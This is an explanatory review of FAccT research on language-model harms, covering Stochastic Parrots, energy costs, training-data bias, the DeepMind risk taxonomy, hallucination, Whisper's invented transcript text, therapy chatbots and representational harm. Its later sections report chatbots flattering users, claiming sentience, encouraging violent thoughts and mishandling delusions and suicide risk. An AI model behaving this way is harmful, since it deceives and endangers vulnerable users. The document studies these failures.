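# Research on large language models and generative AI harms at the ACM FAccT conference

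## How language models became a subject at FAccT

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is a yearly academic meeting on the social effects of computing. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, sponsors it. The organizers of the ninth meeting, held in Montréal in June 2026, invited papers from computer science, engineering, law, the humanities and the social sciences, on subjects ranging from audits of working systems to labor, regulation and political philosophy. Most authors publish a full paper in the proceedings, which count as much as a journal in computer science. The rest publish only an abstract, so they can still submit the full text to a journal in their own field, such as law or sociology. The organizers exclude work on "purely hypothetical concerns", which favors research on harms that can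 be documented in existing systems.

A language model is a program that learns from text which words are likely to follow others, and people now use them mainly to generate text. The text a model learns from is called its training data. For large models, much of it comes from web crawls, which are collections of pages that software has copied automatically from the internet. Claude Shannon proposed language models in 1949, and from the 1980s engineers built them into speech recognition and translation systems, often to pick the most likely sentence from several candidates. The models of the past decade do far more. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Generative AI is a broader term for models that produce text, images, speech or other content. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) groups language models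 with image and video generators as machines for making synthetic media, and argues that "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies.

Bender was also a lead author, with Timnit Gebru, of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which asks whether language models can be too big. Much of the later debate has centered on this paper. Gebru worked on AI ethics at Google, as did Margaret Mitchell, who signed the paper "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The other co-author was Angelina McMillan-Major. Gebru's job at Google ended in early December 2020 in a dispute over the paper. Google said she had resigned, while Gebru said she had been fired. Press coverage, listed from December 3 onward on a University of Washington page called *Stochastic Parrots*, made the paper famous three months before the conference.

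"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues from four premises: larger models use more energy and cost more money, collecting more web text does not make it more diverse, undocumented data creates "documentation debt," and fluent text with no intent behind it misleads readers.

### Size and its costs

The sizes come from a table of twelve models, of which these are half. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.

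| Year | Model | Parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BERT | 340 million | 16 GB |
| 2019 | RoBERTa (Large) | 355 million | 161 GB |
| 2019 | MegatronLM | 8.3 billion | 174 GB |
| 2020 | T5-11B | 11 billion | 745 GB |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 570 GB |
| 2021 | Switch-C | 1.57 trillion | 745 GB |

Between BERT and Switch-C, the number of parameters grew about 4,600-fold and the training data about 47-fold. The two did not always grow together, since RoBERTa has nearly the same number of parameters as BERT but was trained on ten times as much text.

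For figures on emissions and computing costs, Bender and colleagues relied on an earlier study by Emma Strubell and colleagues. Strubell's team estimated that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The procedure included neural architecture search, in which software tries out many designs to find a good one, so the figure is less typical than it looks. The team estimated that a single training run of the basic version of BERT took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. An extra 0.1 points on BLEU, a score for how closely a machine's translation matches human ones, cost about $150,000 in computing for English-to-German translation. Bender and colleagues also raised a concern about justice, noting that people in the Maldives and Sudan bear the damage from climate change while nobody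 builds comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language, published a reply, *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (Goldberg, 2021), on January 23, 2021, before the conference met. Goldberg endorsed most of the paper's content but objected to the question in its title, arguing that none of the paper's concerns is about model size. Small models can also waste energy, learn from bad data and produce slurs, and Switch-C, the largest model in the paper's table, computes more efficiently than some smaller ones. A debate about size might therefore persuade people that small models are safe. Gebru answered on social media that the paper counted the size of the training data as part of the size of the model. Goldberg found this usage odd and added that the paper shows only that a large dataset is not enough, not that it is harmful.

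Goldberg is right that parameter count is a poor measure of energy use, but the claim that nothing in the paper concerns size goes too far. Bender and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers prompted models to reveal personal information from their training data and got more from larger models than from smaller ones. One reader of Goldberg's piece added that larger models are also harder to understand. If a model with 100 parameters could write as well as GPT-3, researchers could search through its workings by brute force, which they cannot do with a model of GPT-3's size.

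Later work at FAccT turned from the energy used to train models to the energy used to run them. Bender and colleagues had already noted that answering users might in time take more energy than training the deployed model. *Power Hungry Processing* (Sasha Luccioni, Yacine Jernite and Emma Strubell, 2024) measured the energy used and carbon emitted when models were run 1,000 times on standard datasets, comparing models tuned for a single task with general-purpose ones. The general-purpose generative models needed orders of magnitude more energy for the same tasks, even after controlling for the number of parameters. The result gives some support to Bender and colleagues' concern about energy use, and also to Goldberg's point about efficiency, since much of that energy goes to general models doing jobs that narrow ones could do.

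In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Gaël Varoquaux, Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker (2025) returned to the field's preference for large models. They disputed the assumptions that better performance comes from greater scale and that every interesting problem needs a large model. They also argued that the demand for computing grows faster than performance does, and that the expense concentrates power in a few companies. This argument concerns how the field spends its money, and it could hold even if each answer became very cheap. According to the bibliography site researchr, the 2025 proceedings also contain a paper by Luccioni, Strubell and Kate Crawford on Jevons' paradox, the observation that a more efficient technology can raise total consumption because people use it more.

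### What large datasets contain

Bender and colleagues argue that a dataset can contain most of the web without representing most people. The developers of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, collected pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67 percent of Reddit's users in the United States were men, and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors have found that between 8.8 and 15 percent are women or girls. Harassment also drives some people off the large sites, and crawlers are less likely to find the smaller sites where they gather, such as blogs on which older people write about ageism.

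Filtering narrows the text again. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to keep the crawled pages that most resembled GPT-2's data, along with Wikipedia and books. The makers of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google used for Switch-C, removed every page containing a word from a list of about 400 obscenities. Most of the words concern sex, and some, such as "twink", are ordinary vocabulary on sites that gay men run for themselves. Social movements also change how people talk about a subject, but a trained model keeps the usage in its training data, a risk the authors call value-lock.

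"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cites good evidence about who writes the web. This is weaker evidence of what a model has learned, because surveys of users don't measure text, and the paper acknowledges that nobody had measured what GPT-3's filter removed. The paper also cites direct tests of models, including some in which models attached more negative words to phrases about people with disabilities. Research on such stereotypes has since become a field of its own, in which researchers disagree about how to measure them.

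Goldberg did not contest that web text is skewed, but objected to the paper's remedy. A model can reflect its data as it is or the world as somebody thinks it should be, and Goldberg complained that the paper assumes the second aim, from a North American and left-leaning standpoint. Goldberg argued that a model trained on text without slurs cannot recognize one in a toxic message, and that historians and sociologists may want a model of old texts with every prejudice intact. If a product must avoid offensive language, Goldberg argued, its makers can deal with that in the product without changing the model.

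Several readers replied below the piece. One said the paper never makes the recommendations Goldberg attacks, and another said the scrapable internet is not "the world as it is" either. Goldberg answered that his claim was only about data, and that a model trained on Reddit should reflect Reddit. But he conceded that the models of the time probably failed even at this, because they over-represented common patterns and under-represented rare ones. The paper is also closer to Goldberg's view on slurs than he acknowledged, since Bender and colleagues object to the list of banned words partly because it removes text in which people reclaim slurs.

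Roman Werpachowski raised a better objection to careful selection later in the same thread. Small datasets can miss small groups altogether. The German Credit Dataset, a favorite in fairness research, has 1,000 entries, and Germany has only about 60,000 Sorbs, a Slavic minority, so the data can hardly show what trouble they have getting loans. Choosing texts by hand also means that the researcher's prejudices, rather than what happens to be on the web, shape the dataset. Both points make it doubtful that a smaller, curated dataset would necessarily be fairer, though neither shows that size brings diversity.

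The size of a dataset most directly affects whether it can be documented. Bender and colleagues use the term "documentation debt" for the situation in which datasets are undocumented and too large to document afterwards. Without a record of what is in the data, nobody can trace a harm to its source or hold anyone responsible for it. They recommend that developers budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much text as that budget allows them to document. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, for example, so outside researchers examined GPT-2's as a stand-in and found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned. Their study shows that inspecting a dataset after the fact can reveal a good deal, if researchers can get access to it. Later researchers have proposed remedies ranging from structured summaries of datasets to new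 institutions for holding them.

### The parrot

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" builds on an argument by Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that a program trained on text has access only to the forms. People speak to communicate something, and they keep in mind what the listener knows. When they read, they picture whoever wrote the words, even a stranger. They do the same with machine-made text, so Bender and colleagues conclude that readers themselves supply the coherence they find in it. On this view, a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" using statistics about how they combine, without any reference to meaning. The paper calls such a system a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by chance.

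*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* gives one case in which machine-generated text misled people and caused serious harm. Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The post was too short for fluency to have played much part, but the paper uses it to argue that smooth prose could hide the signs of an error in longer passages. Evidence that people mistake machines for human speakers has since become much stronger. In a Turing test, a judge converses by text and must decide who is human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, by Cameron Jones and colleagues, reported the result in its title in the 2025 proceedings.

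Many readers took the phrase "stochastic parrot" to mean that a language model can only repeat text, so it can produce nothing new and its right answers are luck. Bender has encouraged this reading. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, Bender said in a November lecture at Harvey Mudd College that correct output is "just by chance" and compared a language model to a Magic 8 Ball. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* also supports this reading in places, denying that generated text rests on any model of the world and asking whether a large model merely "cheats" its way through tests of understanding.

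The claim has proved wrong about the limits of what language models can do. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The model's training data did not contain the answer, and a system that was right only by chance would not produce a new proof that passes such checking.

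The claim about meaning, by contrast, never implied a limit on ability unless one adds a list of the tasks that require meaning, and its authors conceded from the start that models do well wherever manipulating form is enough. A defender can say that mathematics turned out to be one of those areas, and that the OpenAI model had no more intent to communicate than BERT had. This defense is consistent, but it means nobody can use the claim to predict what a model will be able to do. The premise that models are trained only to predict text also describes current systems less well than it described GPT-3, because developers now add reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for success.

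Those who coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" and their readers are still arguing about what it commits them to. The LessWrong post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the phrase has lasted because it covers several claims, so refuting one leaves the others standing. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a close reading of the original passage, calls the analogy "increasingly contested" and points to updates that Bender and Mitchell each wrote in 2026. The title of Mitchell's update denies that AI is a stochastic parrot. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, keep the phrase but ask in what sense the models work, and who is harmed, rather than whether they work.

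Most of the harms in the paper do not depend on the claim that language models are parrots. A model that repeats a stereotype does the same damage whether or not it understands the sentence. Biased components in a system that sorts job applications can deny people opportunities even if nobody reads any generated text. Bender and colleagues themselves treat the leaking of personal information as a separate risk, unrelated to whether text seems coherent. Energy use and documentation debt do not depend on understanding either. Some risks grow with ability, since the paper describes how extremists could fill a message board with invented sympathizers to draw in recruits, and a more capable model would do that better. If models did understand what they wrote, the worry about misled readers would still partly remain. It concerns accountability as well as truth, and nobody is accountable for a machine's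 statement in the way that a person is for a promise.

The argument that has aged worst is the one about wasted research. Bender and colleagues suspected that work on ever larger models was leading the field "down the garden path", away from real language understanding, and they urged researchers to look elsewhere. Their other recommendations hold up without it:

- weigh the environmental and financial costs before starting a project, and report energy use alongside accuracy;
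- choose data for the task and document it;
- identify the people whom a system might hurt, and ask them early what they value;
- hold a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that the project has failed and works out why;
- look into watermarks that would make synthetic text detectable.

### The growth of the subject

Language models are now a regular topic at the conference. Of the 167 archival papers in ACM FAccT's *List of accepted papers* for 2024, 20 (12 percent) have titles that mention language models, GPT, chatbots or generative AI. In the 2025 proceedings, 37 of 206 (18 percent) do. Counting titles gives only a rough guide to what the papers are about. The count misses *Power Hungry Processing*, for example, and papers whose titles mention foundation models or image generators. It also includes one 2025 paper on a model that links pictures to text.

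FAccT received 985 submissions for 2026, up from 812 the year before, and accepted 325, according to ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026). By then language models had also become a problem for reviewers. ACM's rules at the deadline forbade authors to have a language model write their text, but allowed them to use one for grammar and style if they disclosed it. Some reviewers and area chairs suspected undisclosed use, and the program chairs reported that some of them had to spend time enforcing the policy instead of engaging with the papers' substance.

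## The 2022 taxonomy of risks and later tests of it

Bender and colleagues described the dangers of language models while making an argument. At the 2022 conference, in Seoul, a team from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to list the dangers systematically. *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) sorts them into six areas. The paper has 23 authors, all listed at DeepMind. They first held workshops and discussions among DeepMind's researchers to identify risks, including some that had not yet appeared, and then looked for gaps by reading widely, from gender studies and political science to news reports.

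They call a risk "observed" if there was already evidence of it in language models, and "anticipated" if there was not but they thought it likely enough to merit attention. For observed risks, they describe how the harm comes about, the evidence and possible remedies. They discuss anticipated risks more briefly, often based on other technologies. The abstract gives the number of risks as 21, but the paper has headings for only 20, ten of each kind.

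| Area | Observed | Anticipated | One of its risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | 4 | 0 | A model repeats stereotypes: GPT-3 likened "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23 percent of test cases |
| Information hazards | 1 | 1 | A model reveals private data: GPT-2 gave out phone numbers from its training data |
| Misinformation harms | 2 | 0 | A user follows wrong advice about the dose of a medicine |
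| Malicious uses | 1 | 3 | A campaign floods a website with machine-written opinions to fake a majority |
| Human-computer interaction harms | 1 | 3 | Users trust a chatbot too much because it seems human |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | 1 | 3 | Customer-service work becomes scarcer or more monotonous |

Nine of the ten anticipated risks fall in the last three areas, where the harm depends heavily on what people do with a model. Researchers can find a stereotype or a leaked phone number by prompting a model, but they have to study users to find out whether chatbots manipulate them. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that suitable tools for several risks did not yet exist.

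The label "observed" is also weaker than it sounds. The taxonomy classifies cheap disinformation as observed because human raters could not tell machine-written fake news from human-written fake news, and because a student had written convincing fake news with GPT-3. This is evidence that a model can produce convincing fake news, but not that a real disinformation campaign has used one.

### Why a model trained on true text can state falsehoods

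Weidinger and colleagues point out that a language model generates likely sentences, which need not be true. Training text includes fiction, outdated claims and lies, and a model that reproduces it faithfully will give such statements some probability. Removing them would not solve the problem, because a sentence's wording doesn't reliably show whether it is true. "Birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" are worded almost identically, and whether "Obama is US president" is true depends on when somebody says it.

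In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) formally proved part of this argument. A "hallucination" is a plausible falsehood that a model produces. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The proof connects generating statements with judging them. Take all the plausible statements of some kind and divide them into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E. Assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Now set a test in which half the statements come from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked at random. The language model can act as the judge: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise as an error.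 Call the share of wrong judgements err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Then err, the share of errors in the text that the model generates, obeys

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their share of the real source. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training keeps this gap small.

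Suppose the model has learned nothing about the people in a fifth of the source's birthday statements. It cannot distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so it is right at most half the time on that fifth of the test. Even with no other mistakes, its error rate on the whole test is a tenth. Doubling that gives a fifth, and subtracting |V|/|E| lowers it by less than one percentage point, because there are far more wrong dates than right ones. If δ is small, the model must therefore get nearly 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even though its training data contained no false ones.

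In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Santosh Vempala found that the rate of such errors is close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. They found no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that occur more often, such as the titles of well-known books, or to get arithmetic wrong. The proof therefore covers only some of the falsehoods people encounter. A model can avoid errors altogether by always answering "I don't know" or reciting its training text, but then it has failed to learn the distribution of language, which is the purpose of this stage of training.

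Developers train models further before release, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain to the way most tests are graded. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. The researchers want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing models that decline to answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes how training a model on estimates of what people will like can also lead to errors, because the model may learn to give answers that sound right.

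Weidinger and colleagues suggested that language models might face a theoretical limit in detecting falsehoods, since they learn from text without the context that makes a sentence true. The limit may be real, but it matters less if a model can detect when it lacks the information to answer. A model can decline to state a birthday without having learned the date, and Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity contains information about how accurate and how certain its answers are.

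### Invented speech in transcripts

The most detailed FAccT study of invented text concerns speech recognition, although the 2022 taxonomy does not cover models that combine language with another medium. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's transcription system, Whisper, on recorded interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive. The interviews were with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. The team split nearly 40 hours of speech from 437 people into 13,140 roughly sentence-long segments, 5,335 of them from speakers with aphasia.

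The text Whisper made up tended to change from one run to the next, so the researchers looked for it by running the segments in April 2023 and again in May. They picked out cases where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human one. Checking these by hand, they found 187 segments, or 1.4 percent, in which Whisper had added phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. When one speaker retelling Cinderella trailed off after the dance with the prince, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" When another described the rescue of a father and a cat, Whisper added a mention of a "blood-soaked stroller".

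Across both runs, 312 Whisper transcripts contained invented text, and the researchers classed 38 percent of these as harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19 percent of the 312, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13 percent, and false signs of authority, such as links to websites, in 8 percent. The true rate is probably higher, because the method missed invented text that was identical in both runs.

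Whisper invented text in 1.7 percent of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2 percent of those from the control group, and the gap remained when the researchers matched speakers by age, gender, race and education. The likely reason is that speakers with aphasia pause more. On average, 41 percent of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15 percent for the control group. In a regression, the share of silence and the number of words both predicted invented text, while aphasia was no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level. The same problem could affect anyone who pauses a lot, including very old people and people speaking a second language. If an employer ranks candidates with software that reads transcripts of their interviews, an invented sentence could keep someone from being hired.

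OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023, and when Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments that December, only 12 still produced invented text. They found no comparable problem in transcription services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. But the comparison favored the other services, because the researchers had selected the 187 segments on the basis that Whisper had failed on them.

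Later tests have used recordings without speech, so any text Whisper produces is invented. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) examined how the type and length of a sound affect Whisper's output. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that, in that study, a newer version, large-v3, produced text for 40.3 percent of recordings. Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 87 percent for the same version on another set of sounds, and cut it to 27 percent by adjusting the model's internal activity (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026). The rate evidently depends on which sounds the testers choose, and neither study's figure is comparable with the 1.4 percent for recorded interviews.

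Systems from developers other than OpenAI also have this problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three newer ones, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and Funasr-ASR, wrote text for between 25 and 29 percent of recordings that contained only noise. Whisper also remains in wide use. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers have trained other systems on Whisper's transcripts, which could spread its faults to those systems.

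### Chatbots as therapists and companions

Weidinger and colleagues excluded risks that depend on a particular application, giving a psychotherapy chatbot as an example. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) studied that application in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. They drew 17 features of good care, such as not colluding with delusions, from ten guidelines and manuals for therapists. They then tested GPT-4o, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and the older Llama 2, giving each model a summary of the guidelines to follow.

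In the first experiment, the models read short descriptions of fictional people and answered questions from an American survey on stigma, such as whether they would work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatizing answers 38 percent of the time, and the largest Llama 3.1 model did so 75 percent of the time. The models showed no stigma toward people with ordinary daily troubles. All but one showed more stigma toward alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than toward depression. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, because answers to a survey may not predict how a chatbot treats a patient.

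The second experiment comes closer to therapy. A psychiatrist on the team wrote ten messages, two for each of five symptoms, and the researchers checked whether the replies met the guidelines. In one message a person who has just lost a job asks about tall bridges, and an appropriate reply does not name any. In another the person claims to be dead, and an appropriate reply gently corrects this, which none of the general models did. On average the models replied appropriately at most 80 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for 16 human therapists. GPT-4o and the largest Llama model replied appropriately to delusions only about 45 percent of the time. Five chatbots available to the public as therapists or companions replied appropriately about 50 percent of the time overall, a rough figure because each received only ten messages.

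The Llama 3.1 models did much better than Llama 2, but the larger ones did not do better overall than the smaller ones. All these models are now several generations old, so the percentages do not show how current chatbots behave.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm in connection with chatbots. A language model labeled each message using 28 categories, and on a sample its labels matched the researchers' about as well as the researchers' labels matched one another's. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages. In 21.2 percent of chatbot messages, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, and more than 80 percent of chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with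 the user. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

One anticipated risk in the 2022 taxonomy is that users would credit chatbots with human qualities and rely on them unsafely. This has now happened to at least the 19 people in the study. The study cannot show how common such cases are, because the researchers looked for people who had come to harm. Conversations ran longer after declarations of romantic interest or claims of sentience, but the study cannot show that these messages caused the longer conversations, since very engaged users may also invite them. The evidence for manipulation, another anticipated risk, is weaker, because a chatbot can flatter people without having learned to exploit them for some further goal.

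Fraud has more clearly gone from an anticipated risk to an observed one. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2023 researchers had found language models to be effective tools for scams, impersonation and phishing.

### What the taxonomy leaves out

Weidinger and colleagues state most of their taxonomy's limits themselves. They cover the operation of language models but not their training, so they leave out the working conditions of people who label data and the supply chains behind the hardware. They also refer readers elsewhere for longer-term concerns about superintelligence. They had trouble separating operation from training, since most of the energy figures they could find were for training.

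Domínguez Hernández and colleagues cover a wider range of harms. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories at three levels: individuals, society and the biosphere. The harms include the mining of rare earths for computer chips and the concentration of power in the few companies that can afford to build large models. They argue that looking at harms one by one hides how they add up. Millions of biased images, each of which may offend one person, can together change how a society sees a group. A small harm to the climate affects billions of people but is easy to overlook when weighing a model's benefits against its risks.

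They mainly criticize the debate among governments for dwelling on speculative catastrophes. Of the papers they reviewed, 42.5 percent dealt with bias, while at each of the three levels no more than two papers dealt with extreme or catastrophic risks. These counts show what academics were writing about up to mid-2023, but they don't measure how likely or serious a harm is. They also note that they read only academic work in English and that many of the papers had not been peer-reviewed.

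Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, pull the other way. They argue that researchers should prepare for harms before anyone can document them, because developers have strong commercial and military reasons to build systems that act on their own. They treat agency as a matter of degree, and a system has more of it the more it

- achieves a goal without instructions on how to do so;
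- affects the world without a person in between;
- behaves as if it were designed to pursue a measurable objective;
- makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period.

A search engine leaves its user to choose and read the papers for a literature review, while a more agentic system does the whole review from a single request. Most of the harms in the 2022 taxonomy reach people through text that somebody reads or acts on. An agent can do damage without anyone reading its output, and the damage may be slow and spread out. Chan and colleagues mention evidence that a single algorithm for setting rents may have raised housing costs across the United States.

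One objection is that calling software an agent excuses the people who built it. The paper replies that employers can be liable for harm done by their employees, so a system's agency need not reduce anybody's responsibility. Another objection is that such forecasts make the technology seem inevitable. The paper answers that a person can campaign to ban some uses and still work on reducing harm in case the campaign fails. The forecast has held up well. In 2023 the paper could cite only early products such as AutoGPT, and developers now sell agents that carry out long software tasks with little supervision.

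The taxonomy's list of malicious uses omits biological weapons, though they later became a major concern of governments. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence that language models could help people plan an attack. An early study with a handful of students suggested that they could, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 included such a group, and neither found a statistically significant advantage from using a language model. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" for Claude 3 without giving full details. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, and added that obtaining information is only one early step, since an attacker also needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill.

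The last point still holds, but the main conclusion was always limited. Studies this small can easily miss a real effect, and they tested models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, so their results are no reason for reassurance about the far more capable models of 2026.

Weidinger and colleagues also leave open when a model is "safe enough" and who should decide. They suggest stricter standards where more is at stake, and accept that adequate assurance may be impossible for some uses. Much depends on what other help is available. The chatbots that Moore and colleagues tested do badly compared with human therapists. But fewer than half of the Americans who need mental health care receive it, and in a randomized trial, symptoms fell more among people who used a specially trained chatbot called Therabot than among people on a waiting list. The trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts,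 mania or psychosis, and clinicians reviewed every message the chatbot sent. A chatbot could therefore be better than nothing for many people but dangerous for the patients the trial excluded. The DeepMind paper places much of the responsibility for managing such risks on developers, partly because few outsiders have access to the underlying models. This leaves the companies as the main judges of their own products.

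## Representational harm and how it is measured

Discrimination is one of the six areas of the 2022 taxonomy, and researchers usually divide it by type of harm. An allocative harm denies a group resources or opportunities, such as jobs or loans. A quality-of-service harm arises when a system works worse for some groups than for others. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a system causes representational harm when it shows some groups in a less favorable light than others, demeans them or fails to recognize that they exist.

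Language models provide examples of all three. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) reports that people's background, gender and age influenced the decisions models made about them, especially in finance, although the models' summaries were relatively unbiased. A bank that acted on such decisions would cause allocative harm. Whisper, which generates its transcripts with a component that works as a language model, served speakers with aphasia worse because it invented text more often when transcribing their speech. When Li Lucy and David Bamman asked GPT-3 for stories in 2021, it wrote about family, emotions and body parts for feminine characters, and about politics, war, sports and crime for masculine ones.

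Representational harm can occur without allocative harm. In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) describe an applicant whom an algorithm wrongly rates as a credit risk but who gets the loan anyway. The applicant has lost no resources, but may come to think less of themselves because of the rating.

### Hard cases for the definition

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) tested whether Stable Diffusion, an openly documented image generator, exaggerates racial and gender imbalances in occupations. They generated 100 images for each of ten occupations, using the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by the occupation, and compared the faces with American labor statistics. To classify the faces by race and gender, they used CLIP, the part of Stable Diffusion that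 links images to text. They gave CLIP photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender, averaged its outputs for each category, and gave each generated face the label of the nearest average.

By this method, 99 percent of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56 percent of real ones. A slight majority of real flight attendants are women, but all 100 generated ones were women. Real chefs earn nearly twice as much as real cooks and are less often white, yet most of the generated chefs were white and most of the generated cooks were non-white. The errors therefore followed the prestige of the job and did not only enlarge existing majorities. One weakness of the method is that CLIP also helped generate the images it classified, so it may have associated "white" with the look of a developer as well as with the face. But the developers in the sample images do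 almost all look pale and stereotypically masculine.

Such a generator causes representational harm under Blodgett's definition, because it nearly erases some of the people who do the job. A generator that matched the workforce exactly is harder to judge, because it would erase nobody but would repeat whatever injustice had shaped the workforce. Chien and Danks propose judging a depiction against a moral baseline instead of the status quo. If a model shows only White or Asian men when asked what a computer scientist looks like, those men gain an unearned benefit, and it may be permissible to take it away. But an accurate depiction of less-educated people as less creditworthy may be acceptable, and could even help governments widen access to credit. Judging a depiction therefore requires considering its purpose as well as its accuracy.

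Mirroring is also hard to achieve. Chien and Danks point out that a model trained to give the likeliest answer can turn a slim majority into the only answer anyone sees. Careful prompting didn't reliably help either. When Bianchi and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for "a white poor person", most of the faces still had darker skin. OpenAI had added safeguards to its generator, Dall·E, which produced varied faces for occupations, but when prompted for a disabled woman leading a meeting, it showed her listening to someone else.

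A flattering stereotype can cause harm even though it doesn't show a group in a "less favorable light". *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4's stories often called Latina women passionate, vibrant and curvaceous, and associated Chinese characters with kung fu. Each adjective is complimentary, but the harm comes from describing a group with the same few. Chien and Danks add that people held up as a "model minority" may suffer more stress and lower self-esteem.

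The last hard case is a demeaning output that nobody reads. Blodgett's definition counts this as harm, because the system has demeaned a group. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) separates what a system does from the effects, and reserves the word "harm" for the effects. On that view, an unread insult is harmless in itself, though it is still evidence of what the system will write for other people. In experiments on bias, software scores most of the outputs and hardly anyone reads them, so these experiments measure what models produce but not whether it harms anyone.

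### Harm to thought and feeling

Chien and Danks surveyed earlier work and found nine recurring types of representational harm, including stereotyping, demeaning language and erasure. They call most of the definitions "behaviorist" because every type except the denial of people's own identities refers to observable conduct. In their view, such conduct is only a sign of the harm, which is a change in how people think or feel about a group, including their own, that may go on to hurt somebody. For example, a girl might consider fewer careers, or a student might grow anxious about confirming a stereotype.

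Chien and Danks use a case study in which a user asked ChatGPT for famous soccer stars and got men such as Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo. A girl who plays soccer might conclude from this answer that people like her don't become famous for it, and then put in either less effort or more, even though the answer didn't deny anyone a job or a loan. Chien and Danks pose such possible effects as questions and suggest psychological scales for answering them, but they did not measure any users.

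They acknowledge that this would be hard. Surveying people after every conversation would annoy them and bias the sample, and tracing a loss of confidence to one chatbot could take decades. They concede that researchers will often have to use behavior as indirect evidence. The label "behaviorist" is also a poor fit for some of the definitions they criticize. Demeaning language, for instance, is a property of a text, and people can identify it without watching how anyone treats the group it demeans.

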